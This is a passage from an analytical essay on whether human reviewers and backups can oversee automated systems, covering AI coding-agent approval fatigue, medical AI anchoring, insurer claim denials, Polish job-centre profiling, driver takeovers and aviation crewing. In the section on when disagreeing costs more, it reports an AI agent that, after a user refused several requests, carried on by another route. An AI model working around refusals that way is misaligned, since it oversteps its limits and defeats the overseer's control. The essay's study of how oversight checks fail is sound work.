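Michigan's trained investigators could telephone claimants, but that did not guarantee they would keep looking for the computer's mistakes. Reviewers who start out careful often end up approving nearly everything, partly because of automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into two types. A psychologist who follows the software's bad advice despite evidence against it makes a commission error, while one who fails to act because the software raised no alarm makes an omission error. Review does little about omission errors because most reviewers see only what the machine produced; a person checking fraud alerts, for example, does not see fraud that triggered no alert.

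Much routine approval is a fairly sensible response to the job, although the word "bias" suggests a flaw in the reviewer's thinking. A reviewer has little to gain by reading closely if the machine is nearly always right, the caseload is heavy and the boss dislikes delays.

### Rare errors and fading attention

Someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests in a row will probably expect the next one to be harmless too. AI agents are programs that carry out a task in many steps and may edit files or send messages. Many of them ask for permission before each risky step, so their users are often in this position. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

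Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 percent of these requests. That rate proves little by itself, since most of the requests are probably safe. But users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work, so they are willing to refuse when a question seems worth thinking about.

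To see whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and changed the text of one approval prompt in each session to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 percent. They stopped about 17 percent of the commands shown early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those shown after 50 or more other prompts. Some of that drop may be because the people who click fastest see the most prompts.

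Anthropic also ran the commands past an automated checker, which blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The testers had stopped only six of the 116 that it let through, or 5 percent, which fits the earlier suggestion that a good machine's remaining errors are harder to spot. Adding human approval to the checker would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the checker the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were working on somebody else's project and had little to lose. The comparison also counts only catches, so a checker that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. Even so, 13.6 percent is very low for commands chosen to look dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, though the experiment provides no evidence that they would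 do it well after a long day of approving commands.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

Even an attentive reviewer starts from the machine's answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

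| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The exact figures would not carry over to a clinic, because the AI was simulated and made far more mistakes than a hospital would presumably accept.

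A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

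But both groups received advice, so the trial cannot show that bad advice left doctors worse off than no advice. Some of the gap may come from good advice that only one group received. The mammogram study has the same limitation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included a no-advice baseline, and incorrect recommendations pushed accuracy well below it. Riedl and Weidmann found the same pattern in the older advice experiment described earlier, so it seems that wrong advice can make people miss what they would otherwise have seen.

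Some evidence from a working clinic points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and they did not differ significantly in any of five areas, from history-taking to treatment plans, so the doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot wholesale. But the notes could also have matched because the doctors and the chatbot mostly agreed, and the comparison does not show what the doctors would have done if the chatbot had been wrong.

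### Too many cases for the time

Many American states require a health insurer to have a company doctor review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) reports that Cigna's software compared each diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments the company accepted for it, and turned down claims that did not match. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 took about ten seconds.

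Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for those two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors.

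Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. Plan members have since sued the company, according to The Hospitalist.

The former employees said that the doctors did not see the patient's records at all. If they are right, the problem was not tired reviewers losing concentration, because a more conscientious doctor with the same screen could have done no better. The doctors would also have learned little from their mistakes, since one company document estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer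 overturned it seven months after the test.

People who supervise AI agents also run out of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of them also among the 80, the prompt did not show what would happen. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. More time to review such a prompt would not help much unless the user read the script.

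### When disagreeing costs more than agreeing

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. The software added up points for 24 pieces of information, some from the register and the rest from an interview. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, about 30 percent of people were put in the third group, which was meant for those with serious difficulties but in practice received little help. Clerks had the final say, but early figures suggest that they changed the result in just under 1 percent of cases. Other estimates are higher but still below 4 percent.

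AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how the software recorded each change to the computer's answer and required the clerk to type a justification, while accepting the answer required none. Disagreeing therefore meant extra work for a busy clerk and left a record that a supervisor could later hold against them.

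Debbie Day, another former medical director at Cigna, described similar pressure in ordinary case reviews. According to a ProPublica report republished by PNHP, an American doctors' group, Day found a growing number of errors in the files nurses had prepared, and checked the files against guidelines and medical studies. This made her slower than many colleagues. She said some of them pasted in the nurses' denial and moved on. Managed Healthcare Executive reports her allegation that review speed influenced raises and bonuses. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors.

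Refusing an AI agent's requests can also be tiring. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one participant described refusing several requests, after which the agent carried on by another route. The participant could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit. The study suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

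### Whether the requirement itself does harm

Most of the 41 policies in Green's survey do little about any of this. Twenty of them, all passed or proposed laws, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others require more, such as Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State's requirement of "meaningful human review" for some decisions based on facial recognition. But the policies rarely cite evidence that people can do what is required of them, and those that discuss research usually warn that people rely too much on algorithms.

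Green argues that human review requirements legitimise faulty algorithms by reducing public pressure on the agencies that use them. If a rule lets an agency use a suspect algorithm as long as an official makes the final decision, the objection to the algorithm seems to have been answered, so the agency has less need to show that the algorithm is any good. The official can't reliably catch the algorithm's errors, but takes the blame when one gets through.

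This depends on what the agency would have done without the rule. If it would have had to defend or abandon the algorithm, the reviewer's presence has done harm. But Michigan issued more than 40,000 fraud findings with no reviewer, which suggests that some agencies will go ahead either way. Poland fits Green's argument only in part. The ministry intended the software to advise clerks, who had the final say, but this did not protect the software from criticism for long. The national audit office found that it could lead to discrimination, the human rights commissioner took the matter to the constitutional court, and the government scrapped the software after the court ruled that parliament should have decided what data it used.

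The clerks could hardly have fixed those problems case by case. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that the program automatically gave every woman a point toward lower employability, and a clerk who checked the arithmetic would have found it correct. They estimate that 300,000 to 400,000 people a year in the lowest group may have had problems getting help.

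*How context matters* (2025) uses the Polish system to respond to research that attributes over-reliance mainly to the limits of human thinking. It finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology also shape what frontline staff can oversee. This diagnosis is more hopeful than Green's because managers can change some of these conditions, for example by giving clerks more time, but it also means that more things have to go right. AlgorithmWatch found that in many areas the computer effectively decided, while elsewhere staff treated its answer as one part of a broader assessment, so evidence that review works in one office may be a poor guide to whether it works in another.

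Green would let governments use algorithms with human oversight, but he would require evidence that the oversight works, a written justification for using the algorithm, and public approval before the agency starts. If an algorithm violates fundamental rights, adding a reviewer would not make it acceptable. The Polish history supports him, because outside institutions ended the system after its own reviewers had left nearly all its results unchanged. But approval at the outset would not be enough, since a reviewer who performs well in a trial may be approving cases without properly examining them a year later.

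### Changing what the reviewer sees

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. A radiologist would enter a reading, look at the software's answer, and then keep or change the reading. The software cannot influence the first reading, and the hospital also gets a record of how often radiologists abandon a correct reading after seeing the software's answer.

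The evidence for having reviewers answer before they see the machine's answer is mostly indirect. The gains in the Max Planck analysis came from separate diagnoses, and those in Riedl and Weidmann's experiment followed a first answer given alone, but neither study compared answering before seeing the machine's answer with answering after. The drawback is easier to predict, because the reviewer has to do the whole job on every case, which may use up the time the machine was supposed to save. A reviewer in a hurry might also enter a careless guess to get to the machine's answer. Using the procedure on a random tenth of cases would keep most of the time savings and still show how strongly the machine's answers influence reviewers, though it would not protect the other nine tenths.

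Explanations are a more popular remedy. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, lists explainable decisions and a clear interface among its measures in *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). But *Cognitive reshaping* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. A useful display would therefore make answers easier to check, which a persuasive explanation may not do.

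*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a display of this kind for AI agents. An agent can break a user's instructions through a series of steps that each look harmless, so a prompt about the latest step gives no warning. The display restated the user's request and showed what the pending step would do in combination with earlier ones. Compared with a log containing the same evidence, it was associated with better understanding, faster decisions and fewer unsafe approvals, but the study was too small to confirm the difference in unsafe approvals.

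Evidence is firmer for warning people which answers to doubt. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases to assess alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious, deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light, averaged from three other language models' assessments. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

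The light may be a good way to help doctors, but it isn't clear that it made them think harder. It gave them new information about which recommendations were wrong, so they could have improved just by following a second machine's advice. If so, they would be especially likely to accept a bad recommendation that got a green light.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months, much longer than most experiments last. The tutors read conversations between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students, and gave feedback on at least five a week. They called the work "boring" and "tedious", and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. The course used their feedback to revise the assistant only once.

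In the ninth week the researchers changed the interface. The tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to read, and a page where they could share odd or interesting ones with each other. But they were still unsure whether their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for the lack of a connection between a reviewer's intervention and what the system does next.

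The study measured how the work felt to the tutors, but not how many of the assistant's mistakes they found. The filter might make them find fewer if they use it to pick lively conversations and the worst mistakes are in dull ones. The tutors also had no agreed standard, which more motivation would not fix. One tutor noticed treating something as a problem in one conversation and taking the opposite view in another.

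### Changing the conditions of the work

A workload limit should be based on how long a proper check takes. If a check takes four minutes, one person can review about 100 cases in a seven-hour day. An organisation with 400 cases a day needs four reviewers, or a way to pick the 100 cases most worth reviewing, such as the selective review described earlier. It cannot expect the same catch rate if one person reviews all 400.

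Giving reviewers fewer cases does not automatically make them more careful, however. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or refused every action. Others first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people who used them blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who reviewed every action.

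They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them for approval. People approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan warns that the designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the reason. Similarly, the tutors found the amount of work manageable but still got bored.

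Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses at important points. These suggestions are reasonable, although 20 hours of training did not make the Pakistani doctors immune. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes keeping the stronger warnings for actions that are hard to undo, which at least uses the user's limited patience where a mistake does the most harm.

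Protecting reviewers who override the machine also means considering what happens to those who accept its decisions. The Polish software could have required a reason for a random sample of acceptances too, so that overriding was not the only choice reviewers had to justify. An insurer could avoid tying its doctors' bonuses to speed. A supervisor could judge an override by what the reviewer knew at the time, and treat an unexamined acceptance that went wrong as seriously as an override that went wrong. The evidence for these measures is mainly what happened where reviewers lacked protection, along with Albright's finding that bail judges seem to respond to the risk of personal blame. This evidence makes the measures plausible but doesn't show how many more errors a protected reviewer would catch.

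Another remedy is to seed the work with deliberate errors, so that reviewers encounter them more often. Airport X-ray machines can insert the image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag and display a notice afterwards that it was a test. These seeded errors give screeners a reason to keep looking, and quick feedback that most reviewers never get. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's study and the altered recommendations in both trials with doctors were also seeded errors. But those studies used them to measure attention, and did not test whether regular seeding improves it.

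Seeding can also go wrong. If the seeded errors are cruder than real mistakes, reviewers learn to spot the seeded errors instead of the real ones. Somebody must also make sure that a seeded error never takes effect, which is easy for a picture of a bag and harder for a benefit decision that triggers a letter overnight.

### Testing a reviewer

Seeded errors are the most direct way to measure the catch rate, but a precise estimate requires many of them. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the measured rate is 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. With 120 out of 200, the range narrows to about 53 to 67 percent. A team can reach 200 in a few weeks, but an individual reviewer who sees one seeded error a day would need most of a year.

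Measuring the false override rate requires cases where the machine's output is known to be right, mixed in so that the reviewer cannot tell which they are. Without them, a reviewer who rejected everything would score perfectly on the seeded errors. The break-even formula in the previous section uses the two rates to show whether review reduces errors at all.

Time per case is useful mainly for showing that a review did not happen. No doctor can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the time alone is enough to show that Cigna's doctors were not doing so in the cases ProPublica described. Longer times are harder to interpret, because a reviewer who spends five minutes on a case may have been reading carefully or doing something else.

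A reviewer's unaided skill, which is how well they do on cases without the machine's answer, helps to explain a poor catch rate. If a radiologist finds 85 percent of tumours alone but corrects only 20 percent of the software's misses, the likely causes are anchoring, haste or pressure, though the software's misses may also be unusually hard to see. To find out which explanation is right, the hospital can give the radiologist the same difficult images without the software's answer. If the radiologist still misses the tumours, a better interface won't help. The test needs repeating because people can lose skills they seldom use, as the next section discusses.

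Organisations rarely have all of these measures, but most know how often their reviewers override the machine. That figure sets a ceiling on the catch rate. Suppose that 5 percent of the machine's outputs are wrong and reviewers override 0.5 percent of all outputs. Even if every override is right, they have corrected at most a tenth of the errors:

catch rate ≤ override rate / error rate = 0.5% / 5% = 10%

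The override rate limits the share of errors that reviewers could have corrected, but calculating that limit requires an estimate of the error rate from an independent check of a random sample. In Poland, according to early figures, clerks changed just under 1 percent of the categories. If, for illustration, 10 percent of the categories had been wrong, the clerks could have corrected fewer than one in ten of the errors. If only 1 percent had been wrong, they could have corrected nearly all of them.

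A low override rate can therefore show that review is failing, but a high one cannot show that it is working. Here are four imaginary reviewers who each check 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong:

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely objects | 50 | 50 | 0 | 450 |
| Objects with some skill | 500 | 300 | 200 | 400 |
| Objects at random | 500 | 25 | 475 | 950 |
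| Objects very often | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 700 |

The second and third reviewers have the same override rate, but one reduces errors by a fifth and the other nearly doubles them. The fourth has the highest catch rate, at 80 percent, but still leaves more errors than the machine made by itself. A manager who set a target of, say, 5 percent overrides would probably get it, since reviewers can meet the target by overriding arbitrary cases.

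The override log can also miss disagreement. Polish clerks entered the interview answers that the software scored. They had to match what people told them to a fixed list, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. Some clerks chose answers based partly on the category the software would then assign. They had changed the software's decision before it was made, but the log would show that they had accepted it.

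## People kept as a backup for machine failure

A person in the resilience role, kept as a backup, usually has nothing to do until the machine fails, whereas even a reviewer who has stopped reading still has a case on the screen. The backup's value depends on what they do in the few minutes after a failure. That failure may never happen, so years of records may show only that nothing happened.

### From the alarm to the controls

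Suppose a car is driving itself at 70 miles an hour when its software loses the lane markings near some roadworks. The driver has to notice the problem, either because an alarm sounds or because the car starts to drift. They then have to understand the situation, including where the other vehicles are and whether the car has stopped steering, braking or both, before deciding what to do and doing it without jerking the wheel. The car travels about 31 metres every second while they do this.

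In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to take back control. Averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were quicker when the danger was urgent, when the alarm made a sound or vibrated, when they had no phone in their hands, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Because of this practice, the shorter times may understate how long a driver would take on a real road, where they may not have had to take over for months.

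Drivers also vary widely around the average. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control at 70 miles an hour when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which a real car would travel between 60 and 800 metres. Some were presumably in no hurry, but a designer who plans for the average driver will still give the slow ones too little time.

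Studies usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver first steers or brakes, but regaining steady control can take longer. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. If a car's sensors detect a problem 200 metres ahead at motorway speed, the driver has a little over six seconds. That is enough time for most people to take hold of the wheel, but perhaps not enough to respond well to the problem.

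These figures are more relevant to failures that trigger an alert. If the software does not detect a failure, the driver must notice it without help, but the operator in Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash was looking away from the road.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why a human backup is likely to be bad at the job. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the automated ones. The leftover tasks tend to be hard, and the operator no longer gets practice from the easy ones.

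Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching the automatic controls may have become inexperienced again. After taking over, they may be unable to tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or they are handling it badly. A takeover also calls for more skill than ordinary running, because it usually means that something has gone wrong.

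Operators also need time to understand what a process is doing. Bainbridge noted that those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A backup who has to act at once doesn't have that time. They also can't easily stay prepared by watching, because even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

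Some arithmetic shows how little practice the job itself provides. This table assumes that each operator works 1,000 hours a year and that a company employs 500 of them:

| The machine fails once every | One operator meets a failure | Failures in a 30-year career | Failures per year across the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 10 times a year | 300 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 hours | Once a year | 30 | 500 |
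| 10,000 hours | Once a decade | 3 | 50 |
| 100,000 hours | Once a century | 0.3 | 5 |

If a machine fails once in 10,000 hours, its operator goes about a decade between failures, long enough to forget what happened last time. If engineers make the machine ten times more reliable, about three in four operators will retire without seeing a real failure. The company will still have five failures a year, and in most cases the operator on duty will never have dealt with one before.

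Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. She also reported a worry that automated plants were relying on people who had gained their skills by running the plants by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Her account of why skills should fade is persuasive, but she doesn't estimate how much or how fast.

### Whether doctors lose their skill

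Some of the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. The doctor still does the examination, so this is a milder case than Bainbridge's, but researchers can measure how well doctors do when the software is off.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval for the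 drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a drop, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remained. She also points out that the study lacked data on how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. Doctors may well have spent less time on each examination as the clinics got busier.

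Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the examinations done with AI, compared with 22.4 percent of those done without it in the same months and 28.4 percent before AI was introduced. If the doctors had become worse only when the software was off, the rate with AI should have been above 28.4 percent. Their own searching may have declined too much for the software to make up for it, or the patients or the workload may have changed. The difference could also be chance.

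Later studies have not found the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that turned up a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
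|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first period and the last. This is somewhat reassuring, but the estimate for the experienced doctors is uncertain enough that their results could have fallen to about 23 percent, a drop nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors had gained well over a year of practice by the end and might have been expected to improve, so the lack of clear change may mean they learned less than they otherwise would have.

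Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so the harm may be temporary. A temporary effect would fit the speed of the Polish decline. Doctors with decades of experience seem unlikely to forget how to look within three months, but they may have got used to waiting for the software to show them where to look.

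However, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Kudo, Ide and colleagues, studied a Japanese hospital with AI in only half its examination rooms and found no decline in the rooms without it. The doctors there presumably kept switching between rooms too, but the study ran for three years, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems fair.

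Even a temporary loss of skill would matter in a person kept as a backup. A doctor whose software fails can slow down and look harder, and may be back to normal within weeks, but a driver has six seconds to respond.

The risk may be greater for people who never learned to work without the machine. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent where AI was introduced and fell slightly elsewhere. An accompanying editorial warned that trainees could come to depend on the software, which would hide their lack of skill until they had to work without it. Bainbridge had much the same worry about later operators. A hospital that measures only results with AI would not notice this lack of skill.

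### The 737 MAX

Pilots of Boeing's 737 MAX were supposed to back up an automated system that Boeing had left out of their manual, so practice would not have been enough. The system, called MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

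The Lion Air pilots could easily tell that something was wrong because they had several warnings at once, but understanding the problem was much harder. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the nose-down movement as a familiar kind of fault and respond within about four seconds. In its 2020 report on the crashes, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure said that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result "catastrophic".

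The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew met the same fault in the same plane and saved it by switching off the automatic adjustment of the tail. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit. But knowing about MCAS was not always enough. By the time of the second crash, Boeing and the US regulator had published instructions, and the Ethiopian crew at first followed the main one by cutting power to the system. They then struggled to move the tail by hand at high speed. The power apparently came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

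Boeing had not required simulator training on MCAS, but it changed its position after tests in which, as Crootof and colleagues recount, pilots used the wrong procedures for MCAS emergencies. It also redesigned the system to compare two sensors and to stop pushing the nose down repeatedly. The redesign was probably the more important change, because it made pilots less likely to need to take over.

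### Flying with fewer pilots

If one pilot is a backup for the autopilot, an airline may wonder why it needs two. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), prepared for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, assessed the risks of two possible changes to crewing. In extended minimum crew operations (eMCOs), one of the two pilots could rest during the cruise, leaving the other alone at the controls. In single pilot operations (SiPOs), there would be only one pilot.

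EASA concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise was as safe as having two. It wants better cockpit technology and more research before it considers whether such flights are feasible. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), the conclusion was unsurprising because EASA had said in January that cockpits would have to change.

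EASA's main concerns were pilot incapacitation, fatigue, sleep inertia, the loss of cross-checks and physiological needs. Most of these are failures of the remaining pilot, so the second pilot is a backup for the first pilot as well as for the machine. A more reliable autopilot would not replace that function unless it could also cope with a pilot who had collapsed. Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can also delay a takeover, because a resting pilot a few steps away may need several minutes to become useful.

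EASA puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove a pilot, but it does not conclude that flying with one pilot is dangerous, and it leaves open the possibility that a new cockpit could meet that burden. The International Transport Workers' Federation leaves no such opening. Its campaign page, *Safety Starts With 2*, demands at least two pilots at every stage of every flight and describes smaller crews as the start of "automation-driven de-staffing across aviation". The safety argument may be right, but because no improvement in safety could satisfy the federation's demand, the demand must also rest on something other than safety.

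The US Federal Aviation Administration took a similar position on some smaller jets in September 2026, when it withdrew permission to fly certain Cessna Citations with one pilot. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the rules. According to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026), the decision affects about 1,250 aircraft and ends a 40-year-old exemption. This is weak evidence about automation, but it suggests that a regulator who allows a smaller crew on certain conditions has to keep checking that operators meet them.

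### Practice, engagement or a safe stop

The obvious remedy for lost skill is practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that was impossible, giving them a simulator. A crude simulator can teach operators how a process behaves, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one. If a real failure happens once a decade, an operator who practices on four simulated failures a year will have handled 40 by the time it occurs. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general ways of solving problems rather than set responses.

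In medicine, The Decoder reports that the gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad recommends regular sessions without AI and monitoring of doctors' performance. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". But if AI raises detection by four percentage points, as it seemed to in the veterans' hospitals, then for every 100 real patients examined in sessions without AI, doctors will miss adenomas in about four patients that they would have found with it.

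Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make the machine fail on purpose during normal work, because operators would stop trusting the system. Airports do something similar when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images, but a false picture delays a screener by a few seconds, while a false failure in a moving train could cause an accident.

Designers can also give the person enough to do that they never become just a backup. American rules for automatic train controls, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require designers to give the operator "active functions to perform". The system must require the operator to start the train's movement and to stay "in-the-loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time. It must also promptly report what the automation is doing and why.

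Bainbridge thought nobody could watch an uneventful display for more than about thirty minutes. Keeping an operator "in the loop" for thirty minutes is compatible with that limit if the operator is really driving, but much less so if it comes to mean pressing a button to show that they are awake. She noted that factories had tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Keeping operators engaged also means giving up some of the automation, which may be hard to defend if the machine drives better.

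The third option is for the machine to shut itself down safely. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap. If there are several minutes to respond to a failure, a person can work out what is happening and shut the process down by hand. If there are only seconds, the response has to be automatic. She thought engineers should not build the plant if they could not make that response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

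Cars can use the driver as the first backup and an automatic stop as the second. Under a United Nations regulation for automated lane-keeping systems, the car signals the driver to take over and, if the driver has not responded after at least ten seconds, begins to stop. The automatic stop protects against a driver who has fallen asleep, but less well against one who takes the wheel in time and then steers badly.

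A machine can stop safely only if it has somewhere safe to stop. A car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger, and an aircraft cannot stop in midair. The machine also has to detect that it is failing. Bainbridge observed that automatic controls can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control, so she wanted them to monitor for unusual changes and to fail obviously.

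### Testing a backup

Real failures are too rare to show whether a particular person can handle them, so an employer has to simulate them. The test should come without warning, after a long uneventful stretch, and preferably include a fault the person has not practised. It should also record whether the person prevented the accident, since a driver can touch the wheel within two seconds and still hit the barrier. Even someone who handles 20 simulated failures out of 20 could plausibly still fail about 17 percent of the time.

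As with reviewers, testing the person's skill without the machine helps explain a bad result. If a pilot flies well by hand but fails the surprise test, the pilot probably had trouble noticing or understanding the failure, and more hand-flying practice won't help much. *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly recommends measuring doctors' performance both with and without AI.

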